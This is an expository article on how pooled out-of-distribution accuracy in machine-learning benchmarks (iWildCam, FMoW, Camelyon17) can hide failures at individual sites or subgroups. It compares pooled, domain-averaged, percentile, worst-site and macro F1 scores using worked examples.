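# Pooled accuracy and the failures it hides at individual sites and subgroups

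## Pooled test accuracy and the trend that made it persuasive

Pooled test accuracy is the share of examples in a test set that a machine-learning model classifies correctly, regardless of which source each example came from. Researchers often quote it when they test an image classifier on data from new cameras, regions or hospitals, and a single number makes models easy to rank. Across large collections of models, pooled accuracy on unfamiliar data tends to rise with accuracy on familiar data, and many people have taken this trend as evidence that more capable models are also more robust.

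In wildlife monitoring, for example, ecologists use camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, and models that identify the animal in each photograph. Each camera is a *domain* (or site), meaning one identifiable source of data, with its own background, angle, light and animals that regularly visit. Suppose a team trains a model on photographs from 200 cameras. The model's *in-distribution* (ID) accuracy is its score on photographs the team held back from training, taken by the same 200 cameras. Its *out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is its score on photographs from cameras not used in training. Data from a different period also counts as OOD, such as satellite images of a familiar region from a later year.

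Now let the new data come from two cameras. A busy one at a waterhole supplies 900 photographs, and the model gets 810 right. A quiet one in dense forest supplies 100, and the model gets 40 right. Pooled OOD accuracy is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot know that the model fails on most of the forest photographs. In general, if site $d$ supplies a share $w_d$ of the test images and the model's accuracy there is $\mathrm{acc}_d$, then

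$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_d w_d \, \mathrm{acc}_d$$

so each site counts in proportion to the number of images it happens to contribute.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat data as a mixture of domains, each with a fixed distribution, and a shift between training and test data as a change in the mixture's weights. They call the problem *domain generalization* if the test domains are all new, and *subpopulation shift* if the domains are familiar but their proportions have changed. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that tests for subpopulation shift focus on the group where the model does worst, while tests for domain generalization focus on average performance over all test examples. A new camera or hospital falls under domain generalization, so pooled accuracy became the default measure for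 models about to be installed at a new site.

### Three test sets with real sites in them

WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in actual use, rather than ones researchers create by adding noise or changing colours. One dataset has shifts between cameras, another between regions and a third between hospitals.

iWildCam holds 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps in several countries. The model must choose among 182 classes, one of which is "empty" and takes up about a third of the data. The training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras. The ID test set has 8,154 from the same 243 cameras on different days, and the OOD test set has 42,791 from 48 other cameras. Cameras contribute very unequally: across the whole dataset the count runs from a single photograph to 8,494, with a median of 194.

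Koh and colleagues chose *macro F1* rather than accuracy as the main score for this dataset. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. For ocelots, precision is the share of photographs labeled "ocelot" by the model that do show one, and recall is the share of photographs showing an ocelot that the model labels "ocelot". Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over classes, so a species with ten photographs has the same weight as the empty frames. They chose it because protected species are rare by definition and often matter most to the people doing the monitoring. Between the ID and OOD test sets, their standard baseline model's accuracy dropped only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but its macro F1 dropped from 47.0 to 31.0.

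FMoW (Functional Map of the World) consists of satellite images in 62 categories of building or land use, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". Each domain is a combination of a year and a region (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or Oceania). The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. The ID test set has 11,327 images from the same years, and the OOD test set has 22,108 from 2016 to 2018. All five regions appear in all three sets, so only the time period is new in the OOD set. Africa and Oceania supply far fewer images than the other regions.

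Camelyon17 is a pathology dataset. Each example is a small square patch from a slide of lymph-node tissue, and the model must decide whether the centre of the patch contains any tumour. The slides come from five hospitals in the Netherlands. Three supply the 302,436 training patches and, from the same slides, 33,560 ID patches. A fourth supplies patches for tuning. The OOD test set is 85,054 patches from the fifth, which Koh and colleagues picked because its patches looked the most distinctive. Half the patches in every set contain tumour, so random guessing scores 50%. Because the OOD test set comes from one hospital, pooled OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 is accuracy at a single site.

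### The experiment

By 2020 several groups had rebuilt well-known test sets using the original procedures. Models scored lower on the new versions, sometimes by many points, but the drop was almost perfectly predictable from the old score. Existing theory gave no reason to expect such a regular trend. It bounds the difference between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by a measure of distance between the two datasets, which allows a wide range of possible scores.

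In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends. They trained many models on data from one source, varying the architecture, the settings, the random seed and the amount of data, and scored each model on an ID test set and an OOD test set. They then plotted each model as a point, with ID score on the horizontal axis and OOD score on the vertical, and fitted a straight line. In total, they trained about 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations.

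They did not plot raw percentages. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so a relation between two accuracies has to bend somewhere near the top if the models span a wide range. The *probit scale* stretches the ends. It replaces an accuracy $p$ by $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Climbing from 84.1% to 97.7% therefore covers the same distance on the plot as climbing from 50% to 84.1%. On this scale the fitted line is

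$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \text{slope} \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \text{offset}$$

The usual measure of the line's fit is R², the share of variation in (transformed) OOD scores that the line accounts for. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a later study of tabular data, uses the same statistic to determine whether a trend exists and how strong it is.

The main results of Miller and colleagues include these:

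| Training data and new test data | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | a rebuilt test set of small everyday images | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | same classes, images from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | a rebuilt test set of web photographs | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | computer-rendered objects on new textures | 39 | 0.975 |
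| FMoW | later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source almost always moved it along the line. Some models were pretrained, meaning they were trained on a large general collection (here ImageNet) before the task itself. These models fell on the same line as the rest on FMoW but on a different one on iWildCam, which is why iWildCam has two rows.

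The fits for the two WILDS datasets in the table are not equally trustworthy. FMoW's fit is tight, and its R² stayed at 0.98 or above when the team scored models on their worst region instead of the average. However, the plotted models start at 10% accuracy, and models that range from very poor to good can produce a high R² even if the line doesn't help much in choosing between two good ones.

The linear trend is weaker on iWildCam, and the plot's axes show macro F1 rather than accuracy, despite the paper's title. *Data Curation Matters* gives the two plots separate names, which is sensible because a linear trend in either macro F1 or pooled accuracy does not imply one in the other. Many iWildCam species have ten or fewer photographs in the test set, so the scores are uncertain and the error bars wide. For models trained from scratch, the line leaves nearly half the variation unexplained.

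The trend also depends on how one builds the ID test set. An earlier release of iWildCam split photographs from the training cameras at random. Camera traps shoot in bursts, so near-identical frames ended up in both the training set and the ID test set. When Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment on that release, the correlation was far weaker. Pretrained models had similarly high ID scores, but their OOD scores varied widely.

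Some shifts produced no clear linear trend. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, and Camelyon17 models with nearly equal ID accuracy had very different accuracy at the unseen hospital. One case is too little evidence to attribute the Camelyon17 failure to its test set being a single site. The new patches also come from only ten slides, and the team showed in a simulation that close similarity among test images can be enough to disrupt a trend.

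### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offered a small mathematical model that yields such a line. Take two classes whose examples form round Gaussian clouds in a space of $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with spread $\sigma$, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary perpendicular to a direction $\theta$. Its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\|\theta\|\,\sigma}\right)$$

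The probit transform undoes $\Phi$ and leaves the fraction inside, a ratio of signal to noise. In this model, a shift in the data multiplies the centres by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread by $\gamma$, and moves the centres in a random direction that is independent of how the models were trained. The first two changes multiply every classifier's ratio by $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the slope of the line. The random movement adds an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is nearly zero in high dimensions.

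Their simulation used $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$. With these values, a classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy, which is 1 on the probit scale, has a predicted OOD position of 0.7, or 75.8%. One with 97.7% ID accuracy moves from 2 to 1.4, or 91.9%, so it remains the more accurate of the two even though both lose accuracy.

The model is deliberately simple, and it is meant just as much to show how the linear trend can fail. If the noise in the original data is uneven across directions, even adding plain random noise destroys the trend. Giving the noise added to CIFAR-10 images the same covariance as the images themselves raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93, as the theory suggests.

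### What people concluded

Miller and colleagues wrote that "improving in-distribution performance reliably improves out-of-distribution performance as well." A practical rule for choosing a model for data not yet seen is therefore to pick the one with the best in-distribution (ID) score. They limited this rule to cases where the trend holds, and they answered "No" to the question of whether researchers should work only on ID performance.

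They also distinguished two meanings of "robust" that are often confused. A model may be called robust because its OOD accuracy is high, or because it loses less accuracy than other models with the same ID accuracy, which puts it above the line. Better models on the line are more robust only in the first sense.

People sometimes cited the result without its conditions. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the machine-learning researcher Olawale Salaudeen describes a trend in the field towards assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. Salaudeen is a critic of that assumption, so his description may not be neutral. But it matches the usual argument, in which the pooled OOD score rises with capability and robustness seems to need no separate work.

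Later work has narrowed the 2021 finding. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) disputed its generality. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular benchmarks show the trend because they leave out the shifts that would lower the accuracy of models relying on spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that help on the training sources but mislead elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the trend can be an artifact of pooling dissimilar test examples.

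That last objection matters to anyone responsible for a single site. The manager of a nature reserve needs to know whether a better model will do better on the reserve's own cameras, but the line in the scatter plot describes accuracy pooled over 48 cameras. The Gaussian account doesn't resolve this, because it assumes a single shift, with one $\alpha$ and one $\gamma$ for all the new data. Each new camera may well have its own shift, and so its own slope, which could be steep, flat or negative.

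## How sites with different trends add up to one clean line

The pooled scores can form a perfectly straight, rising line even if each new camera has its own slope and some slopes are negative. Pooling averages the cameras' slopes, giving the most weight to the cameras with the most photographs.

### The pooled slope

Let $x$ be a model's ID accuracy, and suppose that accuracy at site $d$ follows its own line across models, $\mathrm{acc}_d = a_d + b_d x$. The *per-domain slope* $b_d$ is the number of points the site gains for each extra point of ID accuracy. Putting these lines into the formula for pooled accuracy gives

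$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_d w_d a_d + \Big(\sum_d w_d b_d\Big)\, x$$

The pooled result is another straight line, and its slope is the average of the site slopes, weighted by each site's share of the images. The same rule holds exactly for lines fitted to scattered data, because a least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the heights of the points. The team does have to score every model on the same images, which keeps the weights fixed.

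Here are five models at three sites, with all accuracies in percent:

| ID accuracy | Site A (60% of images) | Site B (30%) | Site C (10%) | Pooled | Equal site weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| 65 | 57 | 50 | 50 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| 70 | 64 | 55 | 45 | 59.4 | 54.7 |
| 75 | 71 | 60 | 40 | 64.6 | 57.0 |
| 80 | 78 | 65 | 35 | 69.8 | 59.3 |
| **Slope** | **1.4** | **1.0** | **−1.0** | **1.04** | **0.47** |

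The pooled slope is 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.04, and the pooled points lie exactly on the line. But site C loses 20 points, and the model with the best pooled score is the worst of the five there. Weighting the sites equally reduces the slope to 0.47, but the average still rises.

Even a much worse result at site C would not have reversed the pooled trend, because C has only a tenth of the images and can move pooled accuracy by at most 10 points. If accuracy at C had fallen steadily from 100% to 0%, the gains at A and B would still have lifted pooled accuracy by 12.8 points, again in a straight line.

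Pooling also reduces scatter. Suppose there are 48 cameras of equal size, each with the average slope of 1, and each model's score at a camera deviates randomly from that camera's line with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the models' ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 7 points, the line explains about a third of the variation at a typical camera (R² = 0.33). In the pooled scores, the random deviations largely cancel, and R² rises to 0.96. Real cameras differ in size, and a model's deviations at similar cameras tend to go together, so R² rises less in practice. Still, pooled scores can fall close to a line even when the scores at every site are widely scattered.

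The table's numbers are invented, though researchers have measured such slopes region by region in satellite and household images. The same arithmetic works for groups far smaller than a site. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) applies it to single images, measuring how often models of a given overall accuracy classify each one correctly. Some images are easy even for weak models, and others are hard even for strong ones. The success rate rises with overall accuracy on many images but falls on some, such as a photograph of a Dalmatian with a football. Only the more accurate models recognise the ball, which leads them away from the correct label, "Dalmatian".

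Kaplun and colleagues then gathered 1,000 images of this last kind from CINIC-10, 100 for each class. To screen out wrong labels, they kept only images that a strong pretrained model classified correctly. As standard models improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on the 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. Miller and colleagues had found that accuracy on CINIC-10 as a whole rose with CIFAR-10 accuracy along a tight line.

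The researchers chose the 1,000 images for their falling trend, so the images are not a natural site. But the trend also appeared in a model architecture that was not used to choose them, so it was not just an accident of selection. It disappeared in pretrained models, whose accuracy on these images rose with their CIFAR-10 accuracy. Splitting up a test set doesn't always uncover a different trend. On the dog classes of ImageNet-V2, accuracy still rose closely with overall ImageNet accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues later searched standard benchmarks for subsets with falling trends and found some much larger than the 1,000-image set.

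### Why the rule is only approximate on the probit scale

Miller and colleagues fitted their lines on the probit scale, where the pooled slope is no longer a simple weighted average. Let $z$ be ID accuracy on that scale, and let site $d$ have position $y_d = \alpha_d + \beta_d z$. To pool the sites, one has to turn each position back into a raw accuracy, take the average and transform the result:

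$$y = \Phi^{-1}\Big(\sum_d w_d\, \Phi(y_d)\Big)$$

The transform of an average differs from the average of the transforms. Differentiating gives the pooled slope at any point:

$$\frac{dy}{dz} = \sum_d w_d\, \frac{\varphi(y_d)}{\varphi(y)}\, \beta_d$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. It peaks at 50% accuracy and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so a site where the model is right half the time counts about seven times as much as an equally large site where it is right 97.7% of the time. As models improve, the sites' positions change, which changes these weights.

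For the three sites in the table, averaging the end-to-end probit slopes weighted by image share gives 0.96, close to the true pooled slope of 0.92. The pooled points now bend slightly, and their slope falls from 0.99 between the two weakest models to 0.86 between the two strongest. A straight line still fits them with an R² of 0.999, so nobody would notice the bend on a plot.

Medical statisticians call this problem *non-collapsibility*. Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2025), in *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions*, apply the term to any measure for which the effect in a whole population is not a weighted average of the effects in its subgroups. Raw differences in probability are collapsible, but odds ratios and differences on the probit scale are not. Even in an ideal randomised trial of unlimited size, the odds ratio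 changes when the analyst adjusts for a patient characteristic that predicts the outcome. *Making apples from oranges* points out that non-collapsibility is not caused by bias or small samples.

In model testing, the pooled slope can therefore be lower than the slope at every site. Suppose two equally large sites have accuracies of 84.1% and 15.9%, each with a probit slope of 1. Pooled accuracy is 50%, and the pooled slope at that point is only 0.61. An analyst who saw only the pooled plot would conclude that OOD accuracy responds weakly to ID accuracy, even though it rises one-for-one on the probit scale at both sites.

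Some mixtures of sites do produce an exactly straight pooled line on this scale. If all sites share one slope $\beta$ and their offsets follow a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, the pooled slope is constant at $\beta/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$, which is flatter than the site slopes. This result comes from applying a formula in *A transformation perspective on marginal and conditional models* to a large number of sites.

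If the slopes vary too, with variance $s^2$ and no correlation with the offsets, the divisor becomes $\sqrt{1+\tau^2+s^2z^2}$. It grows as $z$ moves away from zero, so the line bends. With an average slope of 1, an average offset of 0 and standard deviations of 0.5 for both, the pooled position is 0 at $z = 0$, 0.82 at $z = 1$ and 1.33 at $z = 2$. Pooled accuracy in this example cannot exceed 97.7%, however good the models become on ID data, because 2.3% of the sites have negative slopes and their accuracy falls towards zero. Over a narrow range of models, though, even this curve would look straight.

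### How bad one site can be

A high pooled score limits how badly a model can do at a large site but says little about a small one. Let $e$ be the pooled error rate and $w$ the site's share of the images. The site's mistakes cannot outnumber all the mistakes in the test set, so its error rate times $w$ is at most $e$. Its error rate therefore satisfies

$$e_{\text{site}} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{e}{w}\right)$$

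If the pooled error is 5%, the error rate could be up to 10% at a site with half the images and up to 25% at a site with a fifth of them. At a site with 5% of the images, the model could be wrong every time. A site reaches its maximum error rate when all the mistakes occur there or when the model gets all of its images wrong.

The baseline model of Koh and colleagues had a pooled error of 28.4% on the OOD test set of iWildCam. If the 48 cameras in that set had equal numbers of images, the bound would allow complete failure at up to 13 of them.

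Comparing the pooled accuracy of two models can also hide a failure at one site. Suppose the old model has a pooled accuracy of 90% and makes no mistakes at a site that supplied 5% of the images. The new model reaches 95%, but it gets every image from that site wrong and every other image right. The pooled error rate has halved, even though accuracy at that site has fallen from 100% to 0%.

Actual differences between sites are usually smaller than these limits. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), a study of fake-news detectors that treats each news topic as a domain, gives typical figures. One detector averaged 88.65% accuracy on a Chinese dataset, with 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science news. Two others were almost tied on average, at 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest topics. Scores on small topics are noisy, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

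### Masking is different from Simpson's paradox

The standard form of Simpson's paradox, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it, requires a trend in the total that no subgroup shares, such as a total that rises while every subgroup declines. The table above doesn't fit this definition because only one of the three sites declines. Writers often use the term more loosely, for a rising average that conceals a declining group.

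This happened with the verbal section of the SAT, an American college admission test. Between 1992 and 2002 the average score rose from 501 to 516. But when analysts divided the students into five groups by school grades, from A+ down to C, the average had fallen in every group, by between 7 and 12 points. Over the same period, the share of students with some kind of A grew from 31% to 41%. As schools graded more generously, the best B students moved up into the A groups, which lowered the average of both the group they left and the group they joined. According to the encyclopedia, it would be a mistake to conclude from the falling group averages that students were getting worse, so the overall average is the better measure here.

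Such a reversal cannot occur when a team tests two models on the same images. If accuracy at site $d$ changes by $\Delta_d$ from one model to the next, pooled accuracy changes by $\sum_d w_d \Delta_d$. The weights $w_d$ are positive and the same for both models, so if every $\Delta_d$ is negative, the sum is negative too. This also holds on the probit scale, because the transform preserves the order of the pooled scores. For medical trials, the encyclopedia gives the general condition that the total cannot reverse a trend shared by all subgroups if the treated and untreated patients have the same mix of subgroups. In model testing, the choice of model takes the place of the treatment.

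The protection disappears when the models are tested on different images. Suppose a reserve tests its old model on 500 photographs from the waterhole camera and 500 from the forest camera, and the model gets 90% and 40% of them right. Its pooled accuracy is 65%. A year later the reserve tests a new model on that year's photographs, 900 from the waterhole and 100 from the forest, and the model gets 88% and 35% right. Its pooled accuracy is 82.7%. The new model scored lower at both cameras, but its pooled score is almost 18 points higher because the second test had more of the easy waterhole photographs. Comparisons of published scores from different years or hospitals can mislead in the same way.

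Full reversals are probably rare. The encyclopedia cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed one, although real data may not resemble random tables. Masking requires only that a small group declines while a large one improves.

Some authors use the name for both. *De-paradox Tree* (2026), which presents an algorithm for finding such cases, distinguishes two causes. One is an unequal mix of groups, as in the SAT data, where the subgroups share one trend and the total shows another. The other is a difference in effects, where some subgroups follow the overall trend and others oppose it, as site C does. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) also applies the name broadly, to language models trained to reduce one kind of bias. Other kinds of bias seemed unaffected when averaged over all contexts, but in ambiguous contexts results had worsened for physical appearance,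 sexual orientation and disability.

The two causes need different remedies. If the mix is unequal, a team can test both models on the same images or reweight the scores to a common mix. If performance really declines at one site, reweighting can change how much the decline affects the average, but only the site's own score shows what happened there.

### Where the weights do differ

In an accuracy-on-the-line plot, all models are tested on the same ID images and the same OOD images, so neither axis can show a full reversal by itself. But the mix of scenes can differ between the two sets. Suppose the ID set is 90% waterhole scenes and 10% forest scenes, while the OOD set has equal numbers of both. In either set, the first model gets 90% of waterhole scenes and 40% of forest scenes right, and the second gets 95% and 30%. From the first model to the second, ID accuracy rises from 85% to 88.5%,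 while OOD accuracy falls from 65% to 62.5% because forest scenes are common enough in the OOD set for the loss on them to outweigh the gain on waterhole scenes.

More generally, let $s$ be the change in minority accuracy, from one model to the next, for each point gained on the majority. With these proportions, the slope of the raw plot is

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5s}{0.9 + 0.1s}$$

At $s = 1$ the slope is 1. At $s = -0.5$ the minority loses half a point for every point the majority gains, and the line still rises, with a slope of 0.29. OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises only when $s$ drops below −1, where the minority loses more than the majority gains. A rising line therefore rules out only the worst trade-offs between the two groups.

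A change in the mix can also matter more than the choice of model. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a software library for testing models on data from several sources. Its experiments changed how labels were distributed within each source between training and testing, then measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. This worst-group accuracy closely followed the size of the change. Worst-group accuracy on in-distribution data was a poor predictor of accuracy after the change, although this second finding comes from only five training runs with different random seeds.

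### Curved relations between majority and minority groups

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of shift systematically in *Accuracy on the Curve*. They trained 500 models on each of six image datasets, combining five architectures with five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. Each training set had a majority and a minority subpopulation, and the OOD test set had equal numbers of both. In three datasets, the subpopulation was linked to the label. In one of these, most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs were outdoors. In the other three datasets, the minority was rare but was not linked to the label.

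Plotting each model's accuracy on the majority against its accuracy on the minority gave a curve, which they called a "moon shape". The points lay close to a single arc, even though models' usually lower accuracy on the minority might have left them spread out over the area below the diagonal. The arc appeared with and without pretraining, after different numbers of passes through the training data, and with three training methods designed to cope with distribution shift. Three subpopulations of equal size also gave a curve, so the curve doesn't require subpopulations of unequal size.

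Some of this curvature comes from the choice of scale. When Liang and colleagues used the probit scale, the relation became straight in the three datasets without a spurious correlation, as Miller and colleagues would have predicted, but stayed curved in the three with a spurious correlation. Over part of the range in those three, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. Over the rest of the range, performance on both groups improved together.

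A controlled experiment supports the view that the spurious correlation plays a role. The team trained models to distinguish things that move by air (aeroplanes and birds) from things that move on land (cars and horses). They always used 10,000 images, half air and half land, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals, and varied only how strongly being a vehicle correlated with moving by air. The relation curved more as this correlation grew stronger.

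They also derived a formula for the gap between the two groups. Let $Y = 1$ for air images and $Z = 1$ for vehicles. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of vehicles among the air images and $\pi_0$ their share among the land images. TPR is the model's accuracy on air images and TNR its accuracy on land images. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)}{P(Z{=}1)\,P(Z{=}0)}\; |\pi_1 - \pi_0|\; |\text{TPR} - \text{TNR}|$$

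If 4,500 of the 5,000 air images are aeroplanes and 1,500 of the 5,000 land images are cars, then $\pi_1 = 0.9$ and $\pi_0 = 0.3$, and the gap is 0.625 times the difference between TPR and TNR. A model that gets 80% of both classes right scores 80% on vehicles and on animals. Lowering its threshold for answering "air", so that it gets 90% of air images and 70% of land images right, raises accuracy on vehicles to 85% and reduces accuracy on animals to 72.5%, because three quarters of the vehicles but only an eighth of the animals are in the air class.

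As the threshold moves further, each additional gain on one class usually brings a larger loss on the other, which produces the curve. Liang and colleagues admit that this account is simplified, since real models with different architectures may differ in more than their thresholds. Another weakness is that the formula assumes the model does not distinguish vehicles from animals within a class. In the team's datasets, these subpopulations differ visibly, in the background or in the object itself, and a model can learn to rely on that difference. The formula therefore leaves out the mechanism that usually makes a spurious correlation harmful.

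The researchers also set the proportions in these datasets, so the results cannot show how often such curves occur at real sites. They do show that it is risky to extend a line beyond the models used to fit it. Where the relation changes direction, a team that has seen only weak models may see minority accuracy fall as majority accuracy rises, while a team with only strong models sees both rise. Liang and colleagues recommend plotting majority accuracy against minority accuracy before using software to choose the model with the best overall score.

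## What pooled, averaged, percentile and worst-site scores each measure

A plot of majority against minority accuracy works for two groups, but with 48 cameras a team usually reports one or two summary numbers. Each summary weights the images differently, so a model can improve on one summary and get worse on another.

Suppose a test set has $N$ images from $D$ sites, with $n_d$ from site $d$. Let $\mathrm{acc}_{(1)}$ be the lowest site accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_{(2)}$ the next lowest, and so on. Let $k$ be a tenth of $D$, rounded down (this needs at least ten sites). For each of the $C$ classes, $\mathrm{TP}_c$ is the number of images of class $c$ that the model labels correctly, $\mathrm{FN}_c$ is the number of images of class $c$ that it misses, and $\mathrm{FP}_c$ is the number of images from other classes that it labels as $c$.

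| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | $\sum_d \frac{n_d}{N}\,\mathrm{acc}_d$ | How often is the model right on a random image? |
| Domain-averaged accuracy | $\frac{1}{D}\sum_d \mathrm{acc}_d$ | How accurate is it, on average, at a random site? |
| 10th percentile across domains | $\mathrm{acc}_{(k+1)}$ | What accuracy do at least nine sites in ten reach? |
| Mean of the worst tenth | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{acc}_{(j)}$ | How accurate is it at an unlucky site? |
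| Worst-domain accuracy | $\min_d \mathrm{acc}_d$ | How accurate is it at the unluckiest site? |
| Macro F1 | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}_c}{2\,\mathrm{TP}_c+\mathrm{FP}_c+\mathrm{FN}_c}$ | How well does it recognise a random class, however rare? |

The worst fraction can be larger or smaller than a tenth. The score equals the domain average when the fraction covers all the sites, and the worst-domain score when it covers only one.

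In the three-site example, pooled accuracy rises from 49.0% for the first model to 69.8% for the last, and the domain average rises from 50.0% to 59.3%. Worst-domain accuracy falls from 45% to 35%, but the worst site is B for the first model and C for the last. Across the five models, the worst-domain scores are 45%, 50%, 45%, 40% and 35%. The score rises at first because B is improving, even though C is already getting worse, and it falls 10 points overall, only half of C's loss. A worst-domain score is therefore much more useful if the team also names the site.

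### How each score can mislead

Pooled accuracy can rise when a team adds images from an easy site or when a model favours the most common answer. On the full iWildCam dataset, a model that always answered "empty" would have a pooled accuracy of about 35% but a macro F1 of about 0.3 out of 100.

Domain-averaged accuracy removes the extra weight of cameras with many photographs but gives those with few a lot of influence. In iWildCam, a camera with a single photograph, where accuracy can only be 0% or 100%, would count as much as one with thousands.

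Worst-domain accuracy depends on where the team draws the boundaries between sites. The accuracy of two merged sites is a weighted average of their separate accuracies, so merging can never lower the worst score and may raise it a lot. FMoW treats Africa as one region, so complete failure in one African country might not show up in the worst-region score. With many small sites, the lowest measured accuracy tends to fall below the true minimum by chance.

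The 10th percentile doesn't measure how low accuracy is at the sites below it. Suppose a model's three lowest accuracies among 20 cameras are 50%, 52% and 60%, and a second model's are 0%, 4% and 61%. The second model has the better 10th percentile, 61% against 60%, although it is nearly useless at two cameras. The mean accuracy over the worst tenth of cameras reflects this failure, at 51% for the first model and 2% for the second.

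Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones, but it can still hide a failing camera because it averages over species, not cameras. Suppose a test set has 100 classes and includes 1,000 photographs of impala and 10,000 empty frames. One camera took 100 of the impala photographs and nothing else. The model labels all 100 "empty" and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy at that camera is 0%, but the F1 score falls only to 94.7 for impala and 99.5 for "empty", so macro F1 falls by 0.06 points. Missing a species that appears in only three photographs would lower macro F1 by a full point.

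Such cameras are plausible because most cameras record few species. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) reports that half of the cameras in iWildCam recorded fewer than five classes and none recorded more than 24 of the 182. If a camera's few species are common at other cameras, even total failure at that camera barely changes the score.

Comparing macro F1 between test sets is also risky, because the average covers only the classes present in each set. Koh and colleagues scored their baseline on two groups of unseen cameras, one for tuning and one for the final test. Accuracy was higher on the test cameras (71.6% against 62.7%), but macro F1 was lower (31.0 against 37.4). They attribute this partly to differences in the mix of species and the share of empty frames.

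### The choices in WILDS

WILDS uses a different main score for each type of problem. The table gives the standard baseline's out-of-distribution (OOD) results. In the Amazon dataset, the model predicts a star rating from a product review, and each reviewer is a domain. In the CivilComments dataset, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Main score | Average accuracy | Main score's value |
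|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | macro F1 | 71.6 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | accuracy in the worst region | 53.0 | 32.3 |
| Amazon | 10th percentile across reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| CivilComments | accuracy in the worst of 16 groups | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Camelyon17 | average accuracy | 70.3 | 70.3 |

The priority for iWildCam is rare species. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues wanted models that work equally well everywhere, including regions with little data. The 16 groups in CivilComments are the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim".

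For Amazon, the aim is consistent accuracy across users. The dataset has too many reviewers for the worst one's score to mean much, so a percentile is a sensible compromise, though a coarse measure. The release used in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) has 100,050 test reviews from 1,334 reviewers, or 75 each on average. If each reviewer had exactly 75, one more correct answer would raise that reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 points, and the percentile would move in steps of the same size. The paper's method and standard training both scored 56.0% on this percentile, which is 42 out of 75, even though their average accuracy differed slightly (72.9% against 73.3%).

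Koh and colleagues considered average accuracy reasonable for Camelyon17 because its classes are balanced. They also wanted to avoid the more complicated slide-level measures common in pathology. With one test hospital, pooled, domain-averaged and worst-domain accuracy are the same number. But the average still gives more weight to slides with larger tumours, because they supply more patches.

WILDS also uses domain-averaged accuracy for a dataset of overhead photographs in which the model must find heads of wheat. Some photography sessions produced many more images than others, so the benchmark gives each session equal weight.

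### When the score changes the winner

Fish, the method of Shi and colleagues, is meant to learn features that work at every site. It copies the model, trains the copy for a few steps, each on images from a different site, and then moves the original model's weights part of the way towards the copy's. This favours changes that help at several sites. The baseline is standard training, which minimises the average error over all training images.

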